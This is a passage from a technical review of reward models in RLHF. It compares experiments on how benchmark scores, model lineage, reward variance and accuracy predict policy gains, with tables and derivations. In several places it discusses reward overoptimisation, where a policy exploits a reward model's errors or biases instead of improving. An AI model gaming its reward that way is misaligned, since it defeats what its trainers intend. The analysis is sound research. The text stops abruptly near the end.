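| POLAR-7B | 63.18 (+6.69) | 56.33 (+8.97) | 60.90 (+5.95) | 70.47 (+5.98) |
| POLAR-1.8B | 62.60 (+6.11) | 52.71 (+5.35) | 60.35 (+5.40) | 68.55 (+4.06) |
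| WorldPM-72B | 60.49 (+4.00) | 49.64 (+2.28) | 58.83 (+3.88) | 67.15 (+2.66) |
| Skywork-Reward-27B | 58.34 (+1.85) | 49.44 (+2.08) | 57.84 (+2.89) | 66.64 (+2.15) |
| Skywork-Reward-8B | 57.92 (+1.43) | 49.22 (+1.86) | 57.04 (+2.09) | 66.08 (+1.59) |
| InternLM2-Reward-20B | 58.09 (+1.60) | 47.70 (+0.34) | 56.15 (+1.20) | 65.25 (+0.76) |
| InternLM2-Reward-7B | 57.82 (+1.33) | 48.06 (+0.70) | 54.95 (0.00) | 64.29 (−0.20) |

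The top four reward models rank in the same order on every policy. Of the 21 pairs of reward models, 19 never change order. The other two pairs both involve InternLM2-Reward-20B, which beats Skywork-Reward-8B only on InternLM3-8B, by 0.17 points, and falls behind InternLM2-Reward-7B only on Llama, by 0.36 points. These averages have no error bars, so both reversals could be noise.

The gaps between reward models vary more across policies than their ranking does. POLAR-7B beats POLAR-1.8B by about half a point on InternLM3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, but by 3.6 points on Llama. WorldPM's lead over Skywork-Reward-27B is 2.2 points on InternLM3-8B and 0.2 on Llama.

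Averaging each reward model's gains over the four policies gives its general strength, which ranges from 0.5 points for InternLM2-Reward-7B to 6.9 for POLAR-7B. General strength accounts for 92% of the variation in gains between reward models on the same policy. The remaining 8% comes from particular combinations of policy and reward model, and includes any noise. Without the two POLAR models, the split is 84% to 16%. In the experiment by Razin and colleagues, combinations accounted for 61%. (That calculation used logarithms of the gains, which is impossible here because one gain is zero and another is negative.)

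Much of this contrast probably comes from the choice of reward models. Three of the four that Razin and colleagues used were about equally good on average, so a change of policy could easily change which came first. In the POLAR experiment, the particular pairing of policy and reward model typically raises or lowers the gain by about 0.6 points. That can reverse the order of two reward models whose general strengths differ by 0.8 points, such as Skywork-Reward-8B and InternLM2-Reward-20B, but is unlikely to reverse POLAR-7B and WorldPM, which are 3.7 points apart.

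The reward models' rankings change more from policy to policy within single task types than in the overall averages. On the benchmarks that Dou and colleagues group as general tasks, WorldPM produced the largest gain of the five conventional reward models on InternLM3-8B (10.8 points) and on both Qwen policies, but the smallest on Llama (5.8 points). InternLM2-Reward-20B ranked fourth on InternLM3-8B (4.7 points) but first on Llama (10.9 points). In coding, InternLM2-Reward-7B raised InternLM3-8B's score by 4.2 points, the second-best result of all seven reward models, but it lowered Llama's score by 11.5 points and came last on both Qwen policies. A developer who cares mainly about one kind of task may therefore need a different reward model for each policy, even though the overall ranking barely changes.

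### How much of POLAR's lead comes from its references

Dou and colleagues tested this on InternLM3-8B by leaving out parts of their method. A 7B reward model trained on the same human rankings, but without POLAR's pretraining or reference answers, raised the average by 3.24 points. Adding references increased the gain to 4.27 points, and then adding pretraining increased it to 6.69. For the 1.8B reward model, the three gains were 1.11, 2.96 and 6.11 points. Pretraining therefore explains more of the lead than references do.

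When Dou and colleagues fine-tuned policies directly on the reference answers, InternLM3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B got slightly worse. Qwen2.5-32B improved by 1.3 points, compared with 6.0 from reinforcement learning with POLAR-7B. Having good answers to copy therefore doesn't by itself explain the policies' gains from reinforcement learning.

POLAR's pretraining may also help explain why it did well on every policy. The pretraining data came from 184 language models and intermediate checkpoints, including the Llama policy, both Qwen policies, and 78 checkpoints of the base model behind InternLM3-8B. POLAR had therefore already trained on outputs much like those it would later score. A policy from a model family not represented in that data would be a harder test.

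### Why larger policies gain less

Six of the seven reward models raised Qwen2.5-32B's average less than Qwen2.5-7B's. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) had seen the same tendency in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, which compared GPT-3 policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters, using a strong reward model as the ground truth. The larger policy started with a higher ground-truth reward but gained less before reaching its peak. The results were similar with reward models of 12 million and 3 billion parameters.

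One possible reason is that a larger policy has less room to improve. Another is that the reward model scores the policy's outputs so similarly that training hardly changes the policy. The reward model also may not accurately rank a strong policy's outputs. A short calculation shows how the predictions of these explanations differ.

For one prompt, let $\sigma_{\mathrm{G}}$ be the standard deviation of the ground-truth reward over the initial policy's outputs. Let $\sigma_{\mathrm{RM}}$ be the standard deviation of the reward model's scores, which is the square root of the reward variance, and let $\rho$ be the correlation between the two rewards. If training with a KL penalty runs to completion, it multiplies each output's initial probability by $e^{r_{\mathrm{RM}}(x,y)/\lambda}$ and rescales the results to add up to 1. When this changes the policy only a little, the gain in ground-truth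 reward and the KL divergence $K$ from the initial policy are approximately

$$\Delta_{\mathrm{G}} \approx \frac{\rho\,\sigma_{\mathrm{G}}\,\sigma_{\mathrm{RM}}}{\lambda}, \qquad K \approx \frac{\sigma_{\mathrm{RM}}^2}{2\lambda^2}.$$

Solving the second equation for $\lambda$ and substituting it into the first gives

$$\Delta_{\mathrm{G}} \approx \rho\,\sigma_{\mathrm{G}}\sqrt{2K}.$$

(Both results are exact if the two rewards follow a joint normal distribution.)

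When a policy's outputs are all about equally good, it has little room to improve and $\sigma_{\mathrm{G}}$ is low. When the reward model can't judge those outputs, $\rho$ is low. Either one reduces what the policy gains from moving a given distance from where it started. Low reward variance doesn't reduce that gain, because $\sigma_{\mathrm{RM}}$ drops out of the last formula, but it makes the policy move more slowly, or less far for a given penalty.

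Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove a related limit for a simplified model in which responses have independent, normally distributed true rewards. However the reward model is built, a policy can't gain more than

$$\sigma_{\mathrm{G}}\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons in the preference data and $p$ is the share of all responses that are suitable answers to a given prompt. Halving the spread of true quality halves this limit. More preference data can't make up for it once $K$ is the smaller of the two terms. Their experiments use a single policy, so they test how the gain grows with data and not how it differs between policies.

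Gao and colleagues' results mostly suggest that the larger policy gained less because it had less room to improve. Its smaller gain was most visible with best-of-N sampling, which uses only the order of the scores, so a narrower spread of scores can't be the cause. In reinforcement learning, both policies reached their peak at almost the same KL divergence. The gap between proxy and ground-truth reward was also almost the same for both, but it should have been wider for the larger policy if the reward model judged that policy's outputs less well. This evidence is suggestive at best because it covers only two policy sizes.

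Hou, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Does RLHF Scale?*, tested GLM policies up to a much larger size, with 9, 32 and 200 billion parameters. With a 32B reward model, the average gain on three benchmarks of mathematics, coding and science questions fell from 4.4 percentage points for the 9B policy to 1.9 for the 200B policy.

Low reward variance is unlikely to explain this decline, at least in the simplest way. Hou and colleagues standardised the scores for each prompt, as GRPO does, so narrow score gaps could have made the updates noisier but not smaller.

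Hou and colleagues suspect that errors in the reward model limit what RLHF can achieve. But the gains also shrank with policy size when they used a 200B reward model, which was as large as the largest policy. On the 9B policy, best-of-N sampling improved results considerably more than PPO. The reward model could evidently select better outputs than the policy learned to produce, so its errors can't be the only limit for that policy.

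The two Qwen policies in the POLAR experiment allow a rough check on how much a policy's room for improvement matters. Qwen2.5-32B starts almost 10 points higher than Qwen2.5-7B. The table shows each gain as a share of the gap between the initial average and a perfect score of 100.

| Reward model | Gain, 7B policy | Gain, 32B policy | Share of distance, 7B | Share of distance, 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
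| POLAR-7B | 5.95 | 5.98 | 13.2% | 16.8% |
| POLAR-1.8B | 5.40 | 4.06 | 12.0% | 11.4% |
| WorldPM-72B | 3.88 | 2.66 | 8.6% | 7.5% |
| Skywork-Reward-27B | 2.89 | 2.15 | 6.4% | 6.1% |
| Skywork-Reward-8B | 2.09 | 1.59 | 4.6% | 4.5% |

With POLAR-1.8B and the two Skywork models, the larger policy gains about a quarter fewer points but closes nearly the same share of the gap between its starting score and 100, as one would expect if it simply had less room to improve. However, no policy can realistically score 100 on all 20 benchmarks, and the result depends on the maximum score one assumes.

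POLAR-7B raises both policies by the same number of points, even though the larger policy has less room to improve. POLAR-1.8B, which uses the same method and also compares outputs with references, does not. POLAR-7B may be better at judging a strong policy's outputs. That would support the third explanation, but the evidence is only a difference between four averages without error bars.

### Two judges on four policies

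*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) reports a partially crossed experiment with Qwen3 models. The reward models are judges that read two stories and write which is better. Some answer immediately, and others reason first. The policies learn through online direct preference optimisation (DPO), in which the policy writes two stories for a prompt, the judge picks one, and the update makes that story more likely relative to the other. A separate 32B judge, trained on Reddit votes for human-written stories, serves as the ground truth. Its verdicts determine each policy's Elo rating, a score based on head-to-head comparisons.

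Raychev and colleagues trained policies of four sizes with a 4B judge of each kind. The next table shows how far the policy trained with the immediate judge was ahead at its peak.

| Policy | Lead of the immediate judge (Elo) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | −35 | −134 to 49 |
| 1.7B | +113 | 43 to 176 |
| 4B | +135 | 49 to 241 |
| 8B | +302 | 158 to 573 |

The order changes only for the smallest policy, where the interval includes zero. The lead seems to grow with policy size, but the intervals are wide and don't account for variation between training runs.

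Reward variance can't explain this pattern directly, because these judges give no scores. They evaluate each pair of stories in both orders, and training discards the pair if the two verdicts cancel out. A narrow preference produces the same training label as a strong one. The judges can still differ in how often their verdicts are right on a policy's stories and in how many usable pairs they produce.

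The experiment also complicates Gao and colleagues' finding that larger policies don't overoptimise sooner. With the reasoning judge, the 8B policy peaked at around step 130 and the 4B policy at around step 320, while the two smaller policies were still near their best when the recorded runs ended at about step 460. With the immediate judge, the 8B policy peaked at step 450. A larger policy can therefore start to decline much sooner, but whether it does depends on the judge. (Gao and colleagues measured distance in KL divergence, so the two results aren't strictly comparable.)

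The ground-truth judge may favour the immediate judges, since it also answers immediately. Raychev and colleagues had another model, Qwen3-235B, compare stories from the 4B policies trained by the two 4B judges. It chose the immediate judge's policy on only 17 of 40 prompts, so the lead of 135 Elo points may partly reflect the ground-truth judge's bias. The experiment also covers only creative writing and policies with at most 8 billion parameters, which are far smaller than today's leading models.

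### An early measure of fit

The comparisons above show how well a reward model trained a policy only after the training was done. Lu, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *It Takes Two*, tried to measure beforehand how well the two fit together, a property they call seamlessness. Their measure, SEAM, looks for outputs that the reward model misjudges and weights each error by how likely the policy is to write that output:

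$$\mathrm{SEAM}(x) = \sum_{y\in\mathcal{X}} \pi(y|x)\,\epsilon(y), \qquad \epsilon(y)=\max\{r_{\mathrm{RM}}(x,y)-r_{\mathrm{RM}}(x,y^*),\,0\}$$

Here $y^*$ is a known good answer and $\mathcal{X}$ is a set of worse ones. The error $\epsilon$ is positive only if the reward model scores a worse answer above the good one. In the version that worked best, GPT-4 wrote 30 worse answers for each question. The other versions used answers to similar questions, or texts altered to fool the reward model.

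In practice, Lu and colleagues replaced the probability with the log-probability divided by the answer's length, because long texts always have tiny probabilities. Log-probabilities are negative, so the lowest SEAM values mark the problem prompts. Taken literally, this substitution also reverses the weighting, so that errors on less likely answers count more. The same error lowers the score by twice its size on an answer with an average log-probability of −2, and by nine times its size on an answer at −9.

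Lu and colleagues made ten policies and ten reward models from Llama 2 7B by varying the amount of training data. They used PPO to train every policy with every reward model on questions from Stack Exchange, and GPT-4 rated the answers. Better policies and better reward models generally led to better results, until further improvements to either brought no benefit. This levelling off could happen even if every policy ranked the reward models in the same order, so it doesn't show that the best reward model depends on the policy.

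Lu and colleagues looked for the cause by having people compare answers from two of the policies. Their best reward model agreed with the human choice about 60% of the time, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Agreement stayed between 60.4% and 60.7% as the Llama 2 model underlying both the reward model and the policy grew from 7 to 70 billion parameters. A larger reward model may therefore be no better at judging its own policy if that policy has grown by the same amount.

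SEAM was useful for choosing training prompts. Removing the 20% of prompts with the lowest SEAM values improved RLHF performance by 4.5%, while removing a random 20% made no significant difference.

SEAM flagged mostly the same prompts for different pairs of models. The flagged prompts overlapped by 72% between the best and third-best pairs, and by 64% between the best and fifth-best. Random selection would give an overlap of 20%. Much of what SEAM detects is therefore common to all these pairs, and roughly a third is specific to one pair. The pairs shared a base model and a source of data, so unrelated models might overlap less.

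SEAM also measures something different from reward variance. If a reward model gave every answer the same score, it would never rank a worse answer above a better one, so every error would be zero and SEAM would flag no prompts. Yet a policy would learn nothing from that reward model, because its rewards would have no variance.

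## Benchmark scores compared with the results of training

Most studies that compare benchmark scores with training results have used only one or two policies. They train the same policy with many reward models and check whether the higher-scoring ones produce better results. Malik and colleagues did this for RewardBench 2, using Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open model with supervised fine-tuning but no reinforcement learning. Benchmark scores predicted the results of best-of-N sampling well. For PPO training, the scores were useful for identifying the worst reward models but not for telling the good ones apart, and some of the highest-scoring reward models gave poor results.

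### Best-of-N sampling and PPO from one policy

For best-of-N, Malik and colleagues had Tulu 3 8B SFT write 16 answers to each prompt from seven public test sets covering mathematics, coding, factual questions, reasoning and instruction following. For each of 113 reward models, they calculated how well Tulu 3 8B SFT would have done if it had always given the answer that the reward model scored highest. Across the reward models, this result had a correlation of 0.87 with the average score on RewardBench 2.

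The choice of policy matters even here. Malik and colleagues also tried three stronger policies, including Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct. These policies got so many of their 16 answers right that the reward model's choice made less difference. The correlation of 0.87 therefore applies to a policy whose answers vary a lot in quality.

Malik and colleagues ran PPO with 17 reward models they had trained themselves. Each PPO run took two days on 16 GPUs, whereas scoring a reward model of this size on the benchmark takes about eight minutes. The prompts came from the Tulu 3 preference data, and the KL coefficient was 0.05. The initial policy averaged 54.1 on nine tasks, while Tulu 3 8B DPO, which learned from the same preference data without a reward model, averaged 60.3.

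Nine of the reward models started from Tulu 3 8B SFT or a later version of it, and their training data included the Tulu preference data. Their RewardBench 2 scores ranged from 49.8 to 68.5, but the final averages of the policies trained with them were all between 59.5 and 60.7. The correlation between benchmark score and final average was −0.26 among these nine, so reward models with higher scores did not visibly produce better policies. The reward model that scored 49.8 was also the worst of the nine at best-of-16, yet the policy trained with it using PPO reached 60.2.

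Despite this plateau, the nine reward models may still have differed in teaching quality. Malik and colleagues report each policy's best checkpoint across several hyperparameter settings, which measures peak performance, not how quickly the policy reached it. The peak is close to what DPO achieved with the same data, so it may depend mostly on the policy or the preference data.

Three more reward models had the same origins but were trained on deliberately flipped preference labels. They scored 41.4, 22.1 and 6.1 on the benchmark, where guessing scores about 25, and the policies trained with them ended at 56.4, 54.2 and 38.0. A very low benchmark score is therefore a useful warning of poor training results.

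The correlation between benchmark score and final average is 0.72 across all 17 reward models, but −0.72 without the three that were trained on flipped labels.

### A reward model from a different starting model

The correlation turns negative because of the remaining five reward models, which had high benchmark scores but didn't match the training set-up. Three of them started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which comes from the same pretrained model as Tulu 3 8B SFT (Llama 3.1 8B) but had different post-training. The other two started from Tulu 3 8B SFT but were trained only on the Skywork preference data, whose prompts differ from those used in PPO.

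The table compares these five with three matched reward models that had similar training. All eight used the same learning rate, and all but the first Skywork-only model trained for one epoch.

| Starting model | Preference data | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Skywork and Tulu | 72.6 | 56.4 | 54.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Skywork and Tulu | 72.1 | 55.7 | 55.8 |
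| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tulu | 69.5 | 54.7 | 56.4 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Skywork | 67.1 | 50.0 | 57.0 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Skywork | 65.8 | 49.2 | 58.5 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Skywork and Tulu | 68.0 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu | 60.0 | 53.6 | 59.5 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu | 58.9 | 53.0 | 60.3 |

(Best-of-16 and PPO results use different sets of tasks, so the two columns aren't on the same scale.)

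Malik and colleagues call the matched reward models "on-policy" and the five mismatched ones "off-policy" or "out of distribution". These labels refer to a reward model's origins and training prompts, not to the outputs it scores. During PPO, every reward model, including the mismatched ones, scored outputs that were on-policy in the usual sense.

The different starting model had the larger effect. The policy gained an average of 1.5 points with the three Llama-based reward models and 6.0 with the nine matched ones, so three-quarters of the gain was lost. The loss is similar when the reward models being compared share the same preference data, at 4.6 to 5.9 points for the combined data and 3.1 to 3.9 points for the Tulu data. Chance alone is unlikely to explain losses this large, because reward models listed with the same starting model, data and training settings led to final averages that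 differed by only 0.8 and 1.3 points.

The matched reward model trained on flipped labels scored only 41.4 on the benchmark, but the policy trained with it reached 56.4, as high as with the best Llama-based reward model.

The effect of using only Skywork data is less certain. The two policies scored 57.0 and 58.5. The better one is 1.0 to 1.9 points below the matched policies in the table, which isn't much more than the variation between near-identical reward models. Malik and colleagues attribute the lower scores to unfamiliar prompts, but missing training data on this policy's own writing may also have contributed, since the Tulu preference data includes outputs from Tulu 3 8B SFT itself.

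Other benchmarks would have been equally misleading. On the original RewardBench, the three Llama-based reward models scored between 88.6 and 89.3, while the best matched one scored 85.9. The Llama-based models also had the highest scores on RM-Bench, which tests whether reward models can ignore differences in style.

Malik and colleagues conclude that a reward model for RLHF should share the policy's lineage. Sharing a pretrained model isn't always enough, since the Llama-based reward models in their experiment shared one with the policy. The experiment can't show how general the effect is, because it used only one policy and all three mismatched reward models came from the same starting model. It also included only reward models with the policy's tokenizer, because training with a reward model that uses a different one is complicated to implement.

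The POLAR experiment by Dou and colleagues allows a rough check on more policies. One of its reward models, Skywork-Reward-8B, is built on Llama 3.1 8B, as is one of the policies. Two others are built on InternLM2, an earlier generation of InternLM3, another of the policies. Among the five conventional reward models, after adjusting for the average gain of each reward model and each policy, these three did 0.3 to 0.6 points better than expected on the related policy. This advantage is small and no larger than the usual variation between combinations of reward model and policy in that experiment. Lineage may therefore matter much less elsewhere than it did for Tulu 3 8B SFT.

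### Three possible causes

Malik and colleagues cite reward variance as a factor in RLHF but didn't measure it in these runs, so the cause of the lineage effect is still unknown. Low reward variance or low accuracy on the policy's outputs could explain it, as either could explain the smaller gains of larger policies. Alternatively, the reward model might score the initial policy's outputs accurately, but the policy might soon find outputs that the reward model scores too highly.

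These explanations predict different results:

| Cause | Proxy reward during PPO | Best-of-16 from the initial policy | Effect of a lower KL coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low reward variance | Rises slowly | Good | More improvement |
| Low accuracy on the policy's outputs | Can rise quickly | Poor | Little improvement |
| Easier exploitation | Rises quickly, even after quality stops improving | Good | Earlier decline in quality |

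The best-of-16 results are evidence against low accuracy as the cause of the lineage effect. They used the same initial policy, and all three Llama-based reward models averaged 54.7 to 56.4, while the matched ones averaged at most 53.8. A reward model that generally misjudged this policy's outputs couldn't have chosen so well among them. The Llama-based reward models could still have been less accurate on the PPO prompts, which differ from the test prompts.

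Low accuracy is a more plausible explanation for the reduced gain from PPO with the two reward models that had only Skywork data. Their best-of-16 averages were 49.2 and 50.0, while the three matched reward models with the most similar benchmark scores reached 51.7 to 53.8. The two kinds of mismatch may therefore reduce the gain from PPO for different reasons.

Low variance would explain why the Llama-based reward models did best in best-of-16 but poorly in PPO, since best-of-N does not depend on the size of the gaps between scores. Scores on a small scale would have the same effect, because a KL coefficient of 0.05 imposes a heavier penalty relative to small rewards.

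Malik and colleagues repeated the mismatched runs with a lower KL coefficient, 0.0325, and found that the gap remained. This reduction is too small to rule out low variance as the cause. By the approximation in the previous section, the gain in reward is inversely proportional to the coefficient. If the benchmark average followed the same rule, the lower coefficient would raise a gain of 1.5 points to about 2.3, still far below 6.0. Closing the gap would take a coefficient of about 0.012.

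The same results are also consistent with easier exploitation of the reward model, because best-of-16 stays fairly close to the initial policy, with a KL divergence of at most about $\log 16 - 15/16 \approx 1.8$, and PPO can move further away. Malik and colleagues also found a bias that a policy might exploit. They compared how reward models ranked the outputs of eight language models on 977 prompts. Reward models built on Tulu, Llama or Qwen each ranked outputs from their own family somewhat higher than the other reward models did. The pattern remained when the researchers separated the reward models by training data.

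With a Llama-based reward model, PPO could therefore push the Tulu policy towards Llama's style instead of towards better answers. However, the bias matters only if it affects the scores of the policy's own outputs for a prompt unequally, since an equal penalty on all of them would cancel out. Malik and colleagues found only a slight bias, and they measured it between language models, not between outputs of a single policy.

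### Earlier comparisons

Researchers had already noticed that reward models with higher benchmark scores don't reliably produce better policies. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained Tulu 2 13B with four reward models they built from Tulu 2 models. The reward models differed in size and in training data, which was either UltraFeedback alone or a larger mix. Before this training, the policy averaged 56.8 on 11 benchmarks.

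| Reward model | RewardBench | Best-of-16 | After PPO | GSM8K after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13B, UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 56.9 | 62.2 | 53.0 |
| 13B, mix | 79.8 | 58.3 | 61.6 | 51.0 |
| 70B, UltraFeedback | 73.6 | 61.1 | 62.8 | 58.0 |
| 70B, mix | 73.9 | 60.6 | 61.8 | 51.5 |

The reward model with the highest RewardBench score produced the lowest average after PPO, but all four averages are within 1.2 points of each other. All four reward models matched the policy's lineage, so this is the same kind of plateau that Malik and colleagues later found. The similar averages hide a larger difference on a set of school mathematics problems (last column), where the best reward model beat the worst by seven points.

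Ivison and colleagues repeated a small part of the experiment on a second policy, a fine-tuned Llama 3 8B with a starting average of 61.3. An 8B reward model raised it to 64.9 and a 70B one to 65.8. They then replaced some of the UltraFeedback prompts with mathematics and coding prompts. With a 70B reward model trained on UltraFeedback, this lowered the final average of Tulu 2 13B only from 62.8 to 62.4, but lowered that of the Llama 3 policy from 65.8 to 58.9, below where it had started. Unfamiliar prompts may therefore hurt one policy much more than another, though the paper reports only one result for each combination.

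*The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) used reward models of varying accuracy to train the small, base and large versions of T5. It had separate reward models for the relevance, factuality and completeness of answers, and compared versions of each that had trained for different numbers of steps. Accuracy on relevance ranged from 49% to 69%. Reward models of moderate accuracy produced the best policies on all three tasks, and the trend was the same for all three sizes of T5.

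Chen and colleagues suggest that highly accurate reward models cause overfitting, but chance could explain their results more simply. They tested many reward models with moderate accuracy and few with the highest, so random variation alone made the best result likely to come from the moderate group. The reward models that scored the final policies also had accuracies of only 70% to 78%, hardly better than the best ones used in training.

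The paper also has some early but mixed evidence that higher reward variance helps. For relevance and completeness, the best-performing reward model gave more variable rewards during training than the most accurate one, but for factuality its rewards varied less. The comparison also seems to measure variation over the whole of training rather than reward variance for a single prompt at the start.

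Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) tested accuracy more cleanly in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*. They trained one policy, Llama 3 8B Instruct, and built ten reward models from that same model by flipping different shares of the preference labels. Each reward model in turn served as the ground truth for the other nine, which gave 90 pairs. For each pair, they divided the policy's gain from training on the other reward model by its gain from training directly on the ground truth. Accuracy on RewardBench pairs correlated with this ratio at 0.75 for best-of-N and 0.64 for PPO.

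These correlations are higher than those within the plateau, probably because some of the reward models were much noisier than others. Even so, reward models with similar accuracy often led to quite different results. Lineage can't explain these differences, since all the reward models and the policy had the same origin.

Wen and colleagues also tested whether accuracy predicts training results better when the policy itself writes the test outputs. For PPO, the rank correlation rose only from 0.61 to 0.65, and for best-of-N it fell from 0.75 to 0.64. These results give little support to Razin and colleagues' warning that accuracy on other models' outputs can mislead. But flipped labels probably reduce a reward model's accuracy on all kinds of outputs. The experiment didn't include reward models with different training data, which could be accurate on one policy's outputs and inaccurate on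 another's.

The quality of the compared outputs mattered more than which model wrote them. Accuracy was most informative for PPO on pairs of one of the best outputs and a middling one, whereas pairs of a middling output and a poor one were more informative for best-of-N. Wen and colleagues attribute this difference to PPO's stronger optimisation, which moves the policy further towards high-scoring outputs and so makes errors among those outputs matter more.

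The fourth comparison used human votes as the ground truth. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) trained one policy, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, separately with each of nine reward models, using DPO instead of PPO. The policy wrote 16 outputs for each of 8,000 prompts. Each reward model ranked the outputs for each prompt, and the top one was the preferred output in the training pairs. Visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare anonymous models, then cast 12,190 votes on the resulting models.

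The nine trained policies received ratings between 1172 and 1216, and the untrained policy received 1178. Four of the nine were rated slightly below the untrained policy, though within the margin of error. Frick and colleagues had selected popular reward models with high RewardBench scores, and among these, higher RewardBench scores correlated with lower ratings from voters. Scores on their own benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations, had a correlation of 0.77 with the ratings. That figure may be too high, because they compared many metrics on only nine reward models and could report the one that fitted best.

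Lineage gave no obvious advantage in this experiment. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B shares a pretrained model with the policy, but the policy trained with it was rated 1176. InternLM2-7B-Reward comes from an unrelated family, and the policy trained with it was rated 1204. InternLM2-20B-Reward, from the same family as the 7B model, produced a policy rated only 1173. However, the experiment used DPO, which uses only the order of the scores, so narrow gaps between them can't slow training. The policy also doesn't write new outputs during DPO training, so it has less opportunity to exploit the reward model. If either low variance or easier exploitation caused the lineage effect in PPO, the effect should be weaker here.

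### Later comparisons

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, started with Tulu 3 8B SFT, the same initial policy that Malik and colleagues used. They trained it using GRPO with each of 17 reward models, built on various base models, and tested the resulting policies on questions about different cultures in many languages. Scores on their own benchmark, CARB, explained more than 60% of the variation in the results, while scores on M-RewardBench, a translated version of RewardBench, explained less than 10%.

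This is hard to reconcile with a large lineage effect. Among the 14 reward models with normal labels in the experiment by Malik and colleagues, whether the reward model started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct or from a Tulu model explains 75% of the variation in the policy's final average. If lineage had mattered that much here, CARB couldn't have explained more than 60% of the variation unless its scores also followed lineage. The use of GRPO may explain the difference, because it would reduce an effect caused by low variance. The tasks, prompts and reward models also differed, so the comparison doesn't establish the cause.

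*Personalized RewardBench* (2026), a more recent benchmark that tests whether reward models can judge answers by an individual user's preferences, reports a significantly higher correlation with best-of-N and PPO results than other benchmarks achieve.

*R-Align* (2026) studies generative reward models, which write out their reasons before giving a verdict. The share of correct verdicts correlated only weakly with performance after RLHF. A score that also measured whether the reasons were sound correlated with that performance at 0.92 to 0.96 on three benchmarks. A reward model that reaches the right verdict for the wrong reasons may do well on a fixed test but give misleading rewards on the new outputs a policy writes during training.

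## Fitting the reward model to the policy, before and during training

A developer who knows which policy a reward model will train can sample outputs from that policy, ask people to compare them, and train the reward model on the comparisons. The Bradley-Terry loss then pushes apart the scores of outputs that the policy writes, which should raise both reward variance and on-policy accuracy, and Razin and colleagues found that it does. In their experiments, the reward model trained without on-policy data also gave the smallest early improvement in ground-truth reward. But a reward model fitted this way is less accurate on other models' outputs, and the fit weakens as training changes the policy.

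### Five reward models for one policy

Razin and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B on 10,000 examples from AlpacaFarm, a public instruction dataset. They then trained five reward models on 33,135 UltraFeedback prompts, starting each from a copy of the fine-tuned policy. The reward models differed in the share of prompts that came with two outputs sampled from the policy: 100%, 75%, 50%, 25% or 0%. The remaining prompts kept UltraFeedback's own outputs, which other models wrote. ArmoRM, which served as the ground truth, labelled all the pairs.

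They also tested the perfectly accurate reward model with shrunken scores described earlier, which they made from ArmoRM. The table calls it compressed ArmoRM.

| Reward model | Reward variance | On-policy accuracy | Off-policy accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% on-policy | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% on-policy | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% on-policy | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% on-policy | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
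| 0% on-policy | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Compressed ArmoRM | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| ArmoRM | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

Going from no on-policy data to only on-policy data doubles the variance but raises on-policy accuracy by just 7 points. Two outputs from the same policy are often about equally good, so they are hard to rank even for a reward model trained on thousands of such pairs.

A reward model can get most of the benefit while keeping some off-policy data. The 75% reward model gets about 95% of the increase in both variance and on-policy accuracy, and its off-policy accuracy is only 3 points below the 0% model's. Replacing the last quarter of the data lowers off-policy accuracy by another 10 points.

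### Which reward models raised the ground truth

Razin and colleagues trained the policy with each reward model for six epochs, using RLOO. The next table shows how well each property predicted the gains after one epoch, when the policy had trained on half of the prompts. Rank correlations are in brackets. "Mean accuracy" averages on-policy and off-policy accuracy.

| Property | Correlation with proxy gain | Correlation with ground-truth gain |
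|---|---|---|
| Reward variance | 0.98 (1.00) | 0.83 (0.71) |
| On-policy accuracy | −0.76 (0.14) | −0.28 (0.20) |
| Off-policy accuracy | −0.93 (−0.94) | −0.51 (−0.54) |
| Mean accuracy | −0.87 (−0.49) | −0.40 (0.20) |
| Average of variance and mean accuracy | 0.68 (0.89) | 0.94 (0.83) |

Variance predicts the gain in proxy reward almost perfectly. The average of variance and accuracy predicts the gain in ground-truth reward better than either alone, because a fast rise in the proxy helps only if the proxy is accurate. Compressed ArmoRM is far more accurate than the trained reward models and has by far the lowest variance, so it strongly affects these correlations. The negative correlations for accuracy therefore don't mean that accuracy is harmful.

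In the first couple of epochs, training on a learned reward model raised ArmoRM's score faster than training on ArmoRM itself. This fits with ArmoRM having a lower variance on this policy than any of the five. Over longer training, the ground-truth reward levelled off sooner with the learned reward models than with ArmoRM, and could start to fall. More accurate reward models usually reached a given ground-truth reward at a smaller KL divergence from the initial policy, as the approximation used earlier for larger policies predicts.

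These correlations appear to cover only six reward models, the five trained ones and compressed ArmoRM, because every published rank correlation is an odd multiple of 1/35, as it would be for six items without ties. With six points, an ordinary correlation has to exceed 0.81 to be significant at the 5% level, and the correlation between variance and ground-truth gain is only just above that, at 0.83.

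It is also the highest of the four values that Razin and colleagues report, one for each set-up. They repeated the experiment with Pythia-1B, then with Pythia-1B fine-tuned on the reward models' UltraFeedback data, and then with GRM-Gemma-2-2B as the ground truth.

With only six reward models, we can also infer the order of the six ground-truth gains from the rank correlations. In each experiment, only one order fits all five published values. The last column gives this order, naming each reward model by its percentage of on-policy data.

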